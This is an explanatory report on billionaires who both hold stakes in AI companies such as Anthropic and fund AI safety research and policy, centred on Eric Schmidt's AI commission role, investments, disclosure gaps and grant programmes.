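# Technology Billionaires Who Invest in AI Companies and Fund AI Safety Research and Policy

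## What it means to own part of an AI company and pay for AI safety work

Several technology billionaires own part of a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) and also pay for research into the harm AI could do. "Investor-donor" here means a billionaire who does both. The best known are Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype; and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. Investor-donors give money to university researchers, groups that test AI models and organisations that advise governments.

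A billionaire who owns part of an AI company and funds AI safety research gains when the company's value rises, and also chooses which research to pay for. Some of that research could lower the value of the billionaire's stake, for instance by showing that a model is too dangerous to sell. Other research could raise it by making the product safer or by reassuring customers and regulators.

### Anthropic's 2021 round and 2026 listing

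Several investor-donors hold stakes in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its co-founder Dario Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). That May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

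Anthropic was then worth $461 million, according to a figure from the data company Pitchbook cited in The Straits Times' *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026). The company went public on 19 November 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest such offering on record, and that the shares closed the first day at $97.17, making the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

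That is about 3,800 times the 2021 valuation. An early investor's gain is smaller than that multiple, because every later sale of new shares shrinks the earlier holders' fraction of the company. At the first day's close, a one percent holding, roughly what Schmidt has according to The Straits Times, was still worth about $17.5 billion. A law that lowered Anthropic's value by one percent would cost the owner of that holding about $175 million.

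More people will soon be in this position. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price, and the company matches gifts of shares by its 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Nobody knows yet how much of this will go to AI safety rather than to other causes, such as global health or animal welfare.

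### Conflict of interest

The most useful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies have financial ties to many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* gives a 2009 definition from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. It defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. Primary interests are the purposes of the work, such as sound research or the welfare of patients. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure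 and regulate than the others, not because it necessarily corrupts people more.

Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it has changed anyone's judgment. Saying that Schmidt or Tallinn has one describes his position and doesn't imply that he has ever made a biased grant.

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep a person's judgment sound and to maintain the public's trust. A person in this position will often say that money would never sway him. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely infer motives reliably, that a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive, and that money can influence people who don't notice it. Asking to be judged by his decisions instead of his finances is a better reply, but many of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, and experts may be able to only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls,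 with respectable reasons on either side, and whether the public accepts them may depend on whether it trusts the person deciding.

The definition fits donors less neatly than doctors, because a billionaire spending his own money owes no one a duty comparable to a doctor's duty to a patient. It fits better when he gives through a tax-exempt foundation, which is supposed to serve the public, when he advises a government, or when the researchers he pays present their results as impartial. In those cases there is a recognisable primary interest, which is an accurate picture of AI's risks and sensible protection against them. How serious the conflict is therefore depends a good deal on the donor's role.

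### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Much of this money pays for dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests of whether an AI model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

Evaluators cannot let a model cause the actual harm, so they give it substitute tasks, such as answering questions a weapon-maker would need answered or breaking into a simulated company network. They try to get the model's best performance, since a model that fails because of a poor prompt or a refusal may still have the ability. They then compare the result with a threshold set in advance. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), begins with preliminary tests. If those cannot rule out a hazardous ability, the company runs deeper tests with careful prompting,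 extra training and software tools that let the model act on its own.

AI companies run many of these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research run them too. The companies' own tests can get little outside review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company just described 25 percent for outside vetting of its test methods, because the company sought such input only "as deemed appropriate".

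What an outside evaluator can find depends on what the company lets it see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort model access into three levels:

- With black-box access the evaluator can put questions to the model and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for example the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.
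- White-box access opens the whole system, including the activations inside the network, and lets the evaluator train the model further.

An evaluator with no access before release has to test the product on sale, whose safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments run for more than 20 working days. Limited access and limited time both make a test more likely to miss a dangerous ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so companies keep a lot of discretion.

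Evaluators have to pay for specialists in biology or computer security to write the tasks, and for enough computing power to run them as often as meaningful results require. The company also pays, mainly for staff to supervise the evaluators and protect its secrets. An evaluator paid by the company it was testing would have a clear conflict of interest. Philanthropic funding can reduce that conflict, but some of it remains if the philanthropist owns part of the company.

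### How donors hold stakes and make grants

Very rich people often invest and give through legal vehicles, and the choice of vehicle determines how much an outsider can learn. A family office is a private company that manages one family's wealth. A venture fund pools money from several investors to buy stakes in young companies. Schmidt has used both. His family office is Hillspire, and The Straits Times also lists the venture firm Innovation Endeavors among his investment platforms. In the United States, neither kind of vehicle has to publish its stakes in private companies, and a venture fund need not name its investors. That is why the estimate of Schmidt's holding relies on unnamed sources, and why it is unclear whether he has sold any of it. Anthropic's listing should help a little, because US securities rules have long required large investment managers to report their listed shares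 every quarter. The rules have also long required anyone who owns more than five percent of a listed company to declare it, but a one percent holder is well below that threshold.

Private foundations are far more open. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company, and in the United States it must file a yearly return, Form 990-PF. The form covers the foundation's assets, investments, salaries and board members, and anyone can request the last three years' returns, according to the Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure of Form 990-PF*. The Hewlett Foundation notes that the form also lists all of the year's grants. Contributors' names are public too, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. In 1983 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described these returns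 as useful to Congress and the public for monitoring foundations.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money goes in and recommends grants later. The sponsor reports its grants but does not have to say whose account each one came from. Charities that are not private foundations may also black out donors' names on the public copy of their returns, according to the Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure Requirements for Foundations*. The same rule covers many of the nonprofits that receive grants, so an AI safety group can often withhold its donors' names. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds for its employees' giving. A good part of the coming donations may therefore be hard to trace.

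Some donors give through a limited company instead of a charity. It isn't tax-exempt, but it can invest, make grants and lobby without having to publish a tax return, as charities do.

A donor can use several of these vehicles at once. A foundation's tax return may list every grant it made for AI safety but none of the AI shares held by the donor's family office. Readers can see the conflict only by comparing the grants with the shares, and there may be no public record of the shares.

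### How a stake could affect giving

A funder can influence safety research most directly by choosing its topics, even while leaving researchers entirely free to report what they find. This influence is hard to detect because each study may be honest and competent, and any distortion comes from which studies went unfunded.

A stake in an AI company could also affect which groups a donor funds. Among groups working on the same problem, a donor may be more comfortable with one on good terms with AI companies than with one that campaigns against them. Applicants can guess this and soften their proposals before any donor has expressed a view.

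Donors also pay for policy work, including reports, advisers and organisations that help draft rules, and some advise governments in person. Rules on AI can change the value of a stake faster than any research finding. A costly testing requirement might even help an established company if smaller rivals could not afford to comply, an effect called entrenchment.

The rival reading is that some people worried about AI first and bought stakes for that reason, hoping to steer the companies or to earn money for safety work. Tallinn is the clearest example. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, told the New York Times that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety, not racing". *One of Anthropic's Biggest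 I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces that statement and the news that the couple moved their stake into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025.

Outside investors probably can't steer Anthropic by vote today. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. Even Amazon and Google, with projected holdings of 14.7 and 13.7 percent, have shares that generally carry no vote, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). An early investor who wants to influence the company has to rely on personal access and persuasion. Investors don't need votes to earn money for safety work, but the conflict of interest remains, because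 a donor who plans to spend the proceeds on safety still has a reason, though an admirable one, to want a high share price.

### Four predictions

If donors' stakes in AI companies shape their giving, their grants should be skewed in certain ways, four of which are specific enough to check against the cases.

1. Investor-donors would rather pay for testing than for work on limits to development. A test leaves the company free to build and sell its next model, whereas a pause or a cap on training cuts into its expected earnings.
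2. They would favour risks that companies can fix. A company can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, or put a filter in front of it. It has no such repair for lost jobs.
3. They would favour methods that need a company's cooperation, such as white-box tests before release. Researchers who depend on access have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it.
4. They would have little to say about market power, including whether safety rules entrench the companies they own.

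The second and third predictions could come true without any bias. A donor with no shares might put biological weapons first because the harm would be so great, and might pay for white-box tests because, as Charnock and colleagues argue, deeper access makes tests more accurate. A better test of the third would be whether investor-donors also support research that needs nobody's permission, such as work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Silence on market power is somewhat better evidence of bias, although most people who study AI safety are not economists and may just be keeping to their subject. The first prediction probably best distinguishes the two readings, because someone who sincerely thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to pay for work on slowing it down, while an owner who thinks only of his shares usually has a strong reason not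 to.

How a safety rule affects an investor's wealth depends on which shares he owns. The owner of a company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause that bound the leader. An investor with stakes in both an established company and its challengers, as Schmidt has in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI, could gain or lose from the same rule. Assessing each case therefore requires a list of the investor's holdings as well as his grants. It also requires a comparison with donors who fund AI safety but own no AI shares or, failing that, with studies of industry sponsorship in other sciences.

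## Eric Schmidt as investor and adviser on US government AI policy

From January 2019 to October 2021, Eric Schmidt chaired a federal commission that advised Congress and the president on AI. During that time, he and funds connected to him invested in dozens of AI companies. The public could read the commission's advice and eventually attend its meetings, but never saw a list of his investments.

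Schmidt had already served on President Obama's council of science advisers and as the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. He ran Google from 2001 to 2011, chaired Google and then its parent company Alphabet until 2017, and stayed on as a technical adviser to Alphabet until 2020, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of him.

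### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence policy act that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) identified Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, as the key lawmaker behind it. The commission was to find ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. The act listed nine subjects for it to study, which appear in organisational papers later released by NSCAI (2020). Six concerned competitiveness, investment, research, skills or data. The other three were the risks of military AI, ethics, and how to manage the technology as it changed. Congress was therefore asking mainly for advice on promoting AI, regardless of who chaired the commission.

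The secretary of defence picked two of NSCAI's 15 members, the secretary of commerce picked one, and the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees picked one each. NSCAI's own list shows that Mac Thornberry, a Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, chose Schmidt. A Democratic senator nominated Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who became vice chairman. The full membership became public on 18 January 2019, and the commission had a budget of $10 million, according to C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*.

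Four of the other members held senior posts at large technology companies that sell cloud computing and compete for government work. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs, and Andrew Moore headed Google's cloud AI business. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist. The rest came mostly from research institutes, universities and earlier government jobs. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked on existential risks at Oxford.

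The commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021. Eleven days later, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) summarised it for two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony*, on behalf of all the commissioners. They warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They asked the government to double federal funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, triple the number of national AI research institutes, fund domestic chip factories, and build a shared research infrastructure of cloud computing, data and test sites.

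If funding doubled each year to reach $32 billion, it would have been about $2 billion in 2022. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that the Biden administration asked for $1.7 billion for civilian AI research that year. The first step was thus close to what the government already planned, but the later ones went far beyond it. Much of the money would have gone to universities, but cloud-based research infrastructure would require buying computing from providers, and the biggest American providers include the four companies whose executives sat on the commission.

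The commission's advice on testing dealt mostly with systems that the government would buy and use. It urged the Defense Department to expand its testing and evaluation as AI systems became more numerous and complex, and it wanted a senior official responsible for AI in each relevant agency. It reasoned that commanders wouldn't adopt systems that fail unpredictably and that Congress wouldn't fund them. It proposed international standards for the testing and use of autonomous weapons, but rejected a global ban as unfeasible and, for the time being, against American interests.

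The final report also called for an independent auditor, risk assessments of AI used by federal agencies, and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected that the report proposed no binding limits for Congress to enact. The omission suited companies that sold AI to the government, although it also followed naturally from the mandate Congress wrote.

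Some of the advice soon became law. Schmidt and his colleagues thanked Congress for including "a number" of their recommendations in the previous year's defence act. One of these had the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defence. The defence act for 2023 authorised $75 million for the commission's recommendations and more than $320 million for the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, according to the Revolving Door Project. (An authorisation permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money separately.) The $32 billion target had still not been met in May 2024, when a bipartisan group of four senators, led by Chuck Schumer, asked Congress to reach it as soon as possible.

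### Schmidt's investments while he was chairman

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies during his chairmanship. His first direct investment was in a start-up called Beacon, about five months after his appointment. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, counts at least 57 AI investments by Schmidt and just one of his funds, Innovation Endeavors. The totals probably differ because there is no agreed definition of an AI company.

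These counts combine Schmidt's direct investments with those made through other people's funds. When he buys shares himself, he chooses the company, but an investor in someone else's fund may learn of its purchases only afterwards. Schmidt's *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2023), a form he filled in for a House committee, describes some of his investments as passive holdings of this second kind. He still gains if those companies do well, but it is harder to argue that he chose them with the commission's work in mind.

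The table sets some of the investments beside the commission's calendar.

| Date | The commission | Investments by Schmidt or vehicles connected to him |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Members start work in private; interim report in November; Congress extends the commission's life by a year in December | Beacon; nearly $17 million from his foundation to a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital in China |
| 2020 | A court orders open meetings in June | Radical Ventures, a fund that he backs, invests in the robotics company Covariant |
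| March 2021 | Final report | |
| May 2021 | Members promote the recommendations | Anthropic's first large round |
| October 2021 | The commission closes | |

The Anthropic investment did fall within his term as chairman. Anthropic announced the round on 28 May 2021, almost three months after the commission approved its report and about four months before the commission closed. Schmidt is unlikely to have shaped the report to benefit those shares, since Anthropic was only beginning to look for investors in early 2021. But he and his colleagues had told Congress in March that they would spend their remaining time getting the recommendations carried out, so for about four months he owned part of Anthropic while promoting a large increase in public spending on AI.

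Some companies in Schmidt's portfolio also sold to the government. He was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military. The Revolving Door Project says Innovation Endeavors invested at least $150 million in Rebellion, but that may be the total for a funding round shared by several investors. In 2020 the Air Force chose Rebellion as one of the companies that could compete for contracts worth up to $950 million. Duality Technologies, an encryption company that Innovation Endeavors had backed, won a $14.5 million contract from the Pentagon's research agency. The commission gave advice and awarded no contracts, so these deals are evidence that Schmidt stood to gain from military spending on AI, not that his companies received favours.

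The Hillhouse investment attracted attention because Schmidt was warning Congress about China at the time. In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* that tax filings showed a foundation belonging to Schmidt and his wife had put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder, a fund that passes investors' money on to Hillhouse. The foundation still held more than $16 million in the fund at its latest filing. Hillhouse had backed Yitu, whose facial recognition software China's public security ministry uses, and had set up a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2021 the commission's final report cited Hillhouse, a "$60 billion behemoth", as an example of the competition facing the West.

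The investment is weak evidence of slanted advice. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* estimates Schmidt's fortune at about $21 billion, and the investment was less than a tenth of one percent of that. The commission also recommended tighter export controls and closer screening of investors from rival countries, which would tend to hurt Chinese AI companies. The case is better evidence of how little outsiders could see of Schmidt's investments, since this one came to light only because he had made it through a foundation.

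The Tech Transparency Project also obtained emails about a trip Schmidt made to China in November 2019. Two months earlier, an employee of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic company, had asked commission staff to suggest people he could meet there "in a personal capacity". A research director at the commission replied that they would be happy to help. Federal rules forbid an official in Schmidt's position from using government staff time for personal purposes. The emails don't show what the staff suggested or how long they spent on it, and Schmidt Futures did not answer the group's questions. If the staff did plan private meetings for him, that would be a clearer breach of the rules than any of his investments.

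### What the ethics rules required

The act that created the commission made its members federal employees, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) noted. Schmidt and many of the others were special government employees, a status for outside experts who work for the government part-time and keep their private jobs and investments. Such advisers normally give ethics officials a confidential list of their financial interests.

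Somebody with a large AI portfolio can lawfully write national AI policy. A criminal statute bars federal employees from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, but the regulations that interpret it exclude broad policy choices affecting a large and diverse group of people. Advice to double the country's AI research budget probably counts as a broad policy choice, whereas advice to buy software from Rebellion Defense would not. The government can also waive the ban for a member of an advisory committee when its need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest.

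EPIC tried to open the commission's work to the public. In its first year the commission held dozens of closed meetings, counting those of its working groups, and heard more than 100 briefings. EPIC asked the Defense Department for records in February 2019 and the commission itself in September, and sued later that month. Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate disclosure, but EPIC then won two rulings:

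- In December 2019 he held that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which meant that it had to hand over existing records on request.
- In June 2020 he held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied as well. The commission now had to announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public and publish its records as it went along. The government had argued that one body could not be subject to both laws.

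The two sides settled in July 2021. EPIC (2021) reported that by then it had obtained thousands of pages and the commission had been meeting in public for months.

The members' finances still stayed secret. EPIC had asked for every member's financial and ethics disclosures. On 30 November 2020, NSCAI (2020) replied by releasing 59 records and withholding in full another 17, which totaled 155 pages. The released material showed that Schmidt's disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms rarely exceed a dozen, according to EPIC (2021). Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, wrote that the commission had withheld Schmidt's entire form.

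The commission's letter cited only "applicable FOIA exemptions". The most likely basis is the Ethics in Government Act, which the Department of Justice lists among the laws that exempt confidential financial disclosures from release. The usual argument for secrecy is that experts would turn down part-time government work if they had to publish their finances. In this case, secrecy prevented the public from comparing the chairman's recommendations with his investments, though ethics officials could do so.

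CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied with all of them. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that the investments were a conflict of interest and were wrong even if they were legal. Schmidt did have a conflict of interest under the definition used in medicine, because he had money in the industry he was advising on.

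Defenders reply that industry knowledge was the point of the commission. Congress wanted people who had built large AI systems, and nearly all of them own technology shares. That is a good reason for appointing Schmidt, as well as Jassy and Catz, whose employers were well known, but not for letting a chairman make new AI investments during his term without publishing them. Schmidt could have stopped buying for two and a half years, or released the list himself, and the commission would still have had his expertise.

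It is harder to tell whether Schmidt's investments changed the commission's advice. Members from universities and research institutes signed the same report as the company executives, and the argument about competition with China was popular in both parties. The commission would probably have asked for much more AI spending under almost any chairman from the technology industry. The omission of binding limits is more open to suspicion, although 15 members agreed to that as well.

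### Salaries in the White House science office

After the commission closed, Schmidt's money reached the executive branch by another route. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science, including AI. Like other federal agencies, it can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act while an outside employer, such as a university or nonprofit, keeps paying them. Schmidt Futures was a limited liability company and reportedly could not fund such posts itself. It gave money to the Day One Project, a programme at the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists that placed fellows in government and paid them.

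Politico reported in March 2022 that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House science office. One was Marc Aidinoff, who spent six weeks on a fellowship before becoming the office's acting chief of staff. More than a dozen of the office's roughly 140 officials were associates of Schmidt, some of them his current or former employees. In December 2022 Politico reported that he had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials across several departments.

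Politico reported that Rachel Wallace, then the science office's general counsel, had raised significant ethical concerns because Schmidt had investments in areas that the office worked on. Winters recounts that the office's legal team urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures paid for.

Schmidt Futures replied that it was proud to help the science office, which it called chronically underfunded. It was one of more than twenty backers of the Day One Project, so the fellows did not depend on Schmidt alone. However, Politico found that White House officials sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. In an internal email in August 2021, an official in the science office wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. If the staff understood the funding that way, the other donors did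 less to limit the fellows' dependence on Schmidt than their number suggests.

In January 2023 Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, asked the science office for a list of everyone on such an assignment and for all its communications with the federation and Schmidt Futures. Grassley (2023) pointed to Schmidt's reported investments in Google, Rebellion Defense, Abacus.AI and SandboxAQ, a company that combines AI with quantum technology. He also asked how the office checked such appointments for conflicts of interest.

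Neither Politico nor Grassley identified an AI policy that the fellows had changed in Schmidt's favour. Many worked on unrelated subjects, and at least one was at the Department of Education. But a donor who helps pay officials can expect them to take his calls, and some officials may hope to work for him later. Such influence seldom leaves a record, which is presumably why the office's lawyers preferred to avoid the arrangement.

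### The Special Competitive Studies Project

In October 2021, the month the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the commission's work with private money. According to the biography in a hearing record from U.S. Congress (2023), the project's purpose is to make recommendations that strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. It was modeled on a Cold War study project that the Rockefeller family had paid for. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the original, lent his name to the new one.

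At least a dozen of the commission's staff moved to the new project, including Ylli Bajraktari, who was executive director of the commission and then of the project. Robert Work joined too. The project is a programme of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which also invested in the Hillhouse feeder fund. The Tech Transparency Project observed that profits from Chinese AI companies may therefore help to pay for warnings about those companies. That is possible, though a $16 million holding can supply only a small part of the new project's budget.

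The laws that EPIC used against the commission apply to government bodies. The new project is a charity, so it can meet in private, choose what to publish and leave its chairman's investments out of its reports. It has no official standing, and Congress can ignore it, but many of the same people kept making similar recommendations to the same officials and were required to disclose less.

The project prefers rules for particular uses of AI to rules for AI in general. In *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), it advised the government to work through existing regulators, so that the agency responsible for medical devices, for example, would also deal with AI in them. It wanted regulators to concentrate on uses with large consequences, and in November 2023 it published a method for identifying them with the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Under this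 method, officials weigh the size and likelihood of both harms and benefits. This approach puts most of the burden on whoever uses a model in a hospital or a bank, and the model's developer has fewer duties than under a law requiring tests before release.

The project's tone was sometimes more hostile to regulation than its formal proposals. Winters noted an early blog post that described protective AI rules as a product of "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". Schmidt said in a December 2021 interview that the government should wait until something bad happened and then work out how to regulate it, because rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. In 2023, when some researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, he opposed it, saying it would "simply benefit China".

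Schmidt had been making the argument about China since 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have come from his Anthropic shares. But he had a much larger and older stake in Google, and an owner of AI shares could be expected to take these positions.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

By 2025 Schmidt was arguing for more government control. That March he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and has advised Musk's company xAI. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sold training data and model testing to AI companies and the US military. All three had ties to the industry, and Wang's company stood to gain directly from a requirement to test models.

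"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper that Schmidt co-wrote, is about AI that surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Its main proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country came close to building an AI system that it could use to dominate the others, its rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the project first, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. If every government expects this, none can safely race for a monopoly. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the great powers are already in this position. Critics doubt the analogy because a nuclear launch is easy to recognise, whereas nobody has agreed on how much progress in AI would justify an attack.

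*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes two further aims. The first is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their models from theft, and the models would carry safeguards against misuse for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The paper's second aim is national strength, which includes making more chips at home and attracting foreign scientists.

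They criticise a "hands-off" strategy under which the government would impose no requirements on AI companies, not even tests of whether a model can help make weapons. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because countries could not check that others were complying, and a secret government crash programme, because it would provoke China. They point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once its parameters are public, even if it gives terrorists the means of mass killing.

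Much of this is what one might expect an investor in frontier AI companies to favour. It prioritises testing over a pause and focuses on biological and cyber misuse. Limits on open-weight models would tend to help Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, but could hurt Schmidt's stake in Mistral, which releases the weights of many of its models.

Schmidt's investments alone do not easily explain the paper's central proposal. He and his co-authors accept that foreign governments would have reason to cripple a leading American AI project, and they advise the US government against trying to win the race outright. Someone who cared only about the value of his AI shares would be unlikely to draw attention to the data centres as targets. His Anthropic stake also does not easily explain why his position has changed since 2021, because he already owned it when he said that regulation could wait.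 The rapid improvement of AI models in the intervening years is a simpler explanation.

### Schmidt's policy role since 2025

Schmidt has remained a go-between for the AI industry and the government. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described Washington's warm reception of the large AI companies and featured him prominently. That week, his project held a large AI exhibition in the city, and Anthropic announced models designed for US national security agencies. The officials whom Schmidt's project advises on adopting AI had become possible customers of a company he partly owned.

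In April 2025 Schmidt told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that AI needed energy "in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever", and needed it quickly. He had earlier told a Special Competitive Studies Project conference that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than constrain AI. He has since founded Bolt Data & Energy, which plans to build large AI data centres. A Revolving Door Project profile updated in the summer of 2026 also lists him as chairman of SandboxAQ and chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space. SandboxAQ has spent $450,000 since 2023 on lobbying the federal government about AI and quantum computing.

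Schmidt also served on a national commission on biotechnology, but most of his recent advice on AI has come from outside government. Disclosure rules are looser in some ways for private witnesses than for commissioners. Before he testified to a House committee on China in May 2023, he had to state whether he was a director, officer or adviser of any organization with an interest in the subject. He named his family office, SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics, Rebellion Defense and several charities, and mentioned "numerous investments" without listing them. The form is public, unlike the 38 pages he had given the commission, but it covers positions and not shares, so he did not have to mention that he had owned part of Anthropic for two years.

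## The AI safety research that Schmidt Sciences pays for

Schmidt also pays for technical research on AI safety, most of it at universities. The money goes through Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit he and his wife Wendy founded in 2024, which also funds astronomy, biology and climate research. It is a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, according to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*. The fund also runs the Special Competitive Studies Project and invested in the Hillhouse feeder fund. The Schmidts' fund had $1.59 billion in assets and $313 million in expenses in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*.

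In February 2025 the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences launched a programme called AI Safety Science with $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. According to the launch announcement, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the programme aims to develop technical methods for testing and evaluating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Better tests should make the models less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. Schmidt Sciences now calls the programme the Science of Trustworthy AI.

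### The first research agenda

Researchers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. The programme's draft agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), says that few benchmarks have a clear scientific basis and that new models soon make them outdated. Schmidt Sciences wanted ways of designing tests that would work on many models and stay useful as the technology changed.

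The agenda describes several ways a test can mislead. The questions may have appeared in the model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory rather than ability. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one. A safety result for one AI agent (a model that can take actions on its own) may not hold for a group of agents working together. A language model used to grade another has biases of its own.

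Companies also have to decide how high a model must score before they treat it as dangerous. Schmidt Sciences wrote that people currently do this "only by intuition", and cited Anthropic's safety policy as an example. Schmidt had owned part of Anthropic for three years when his charity published this criticism.

The applied half of the agenda is closer to what an investor might want. Schmidt Sciences offers money for tests of weaknesses that are "currently a barrier to LLMs being more deeply integrated into important industries", such as education and healthcare. These weaknesses include inaccuracy, hate speech, deception and breaches of privacy. Both a hospital considering an AI system and the company hoping to sell it have good reason to want such tests.

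### How Schmidt Sciences chooses and pays researchers

Schmidt Sciences does not accept unsolicited proposals, so researchers have to wait for a call. It opened one in March 2025 on reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer. Applicants first described, in at most 500 words, what they considered the most critical safety problem or opportunity in this approach. Schmidt Sciences then invited some of them to write full proposals. Its *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) lists the main criteria: fit with the call and the agenda, likely effect on AI safety, novelty, and the applicant's track record. Grants were for up to $500,000 over 12 to 18 months.

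In a later call, Schmidt Sciences said that its staff and external reviewers would judge the proposals. Under the published procedures, Eric Schmidt has no part in picking projects. That makes it less likely that he favours particular grantees, but he could still influence the research agenda, since the staff write the calls and he and his wife support the organisation that employs them.

Besides funding, grantees get computing power from the Center for AI Safety, which Schmidt's co-author Dan Hendrycks directs. OpenAI gives them credits to query its models, which amounts to black-box access. Schmidt Sciences also holds a yearly meeting where grantees can meet safety researchers from the frontier companies.

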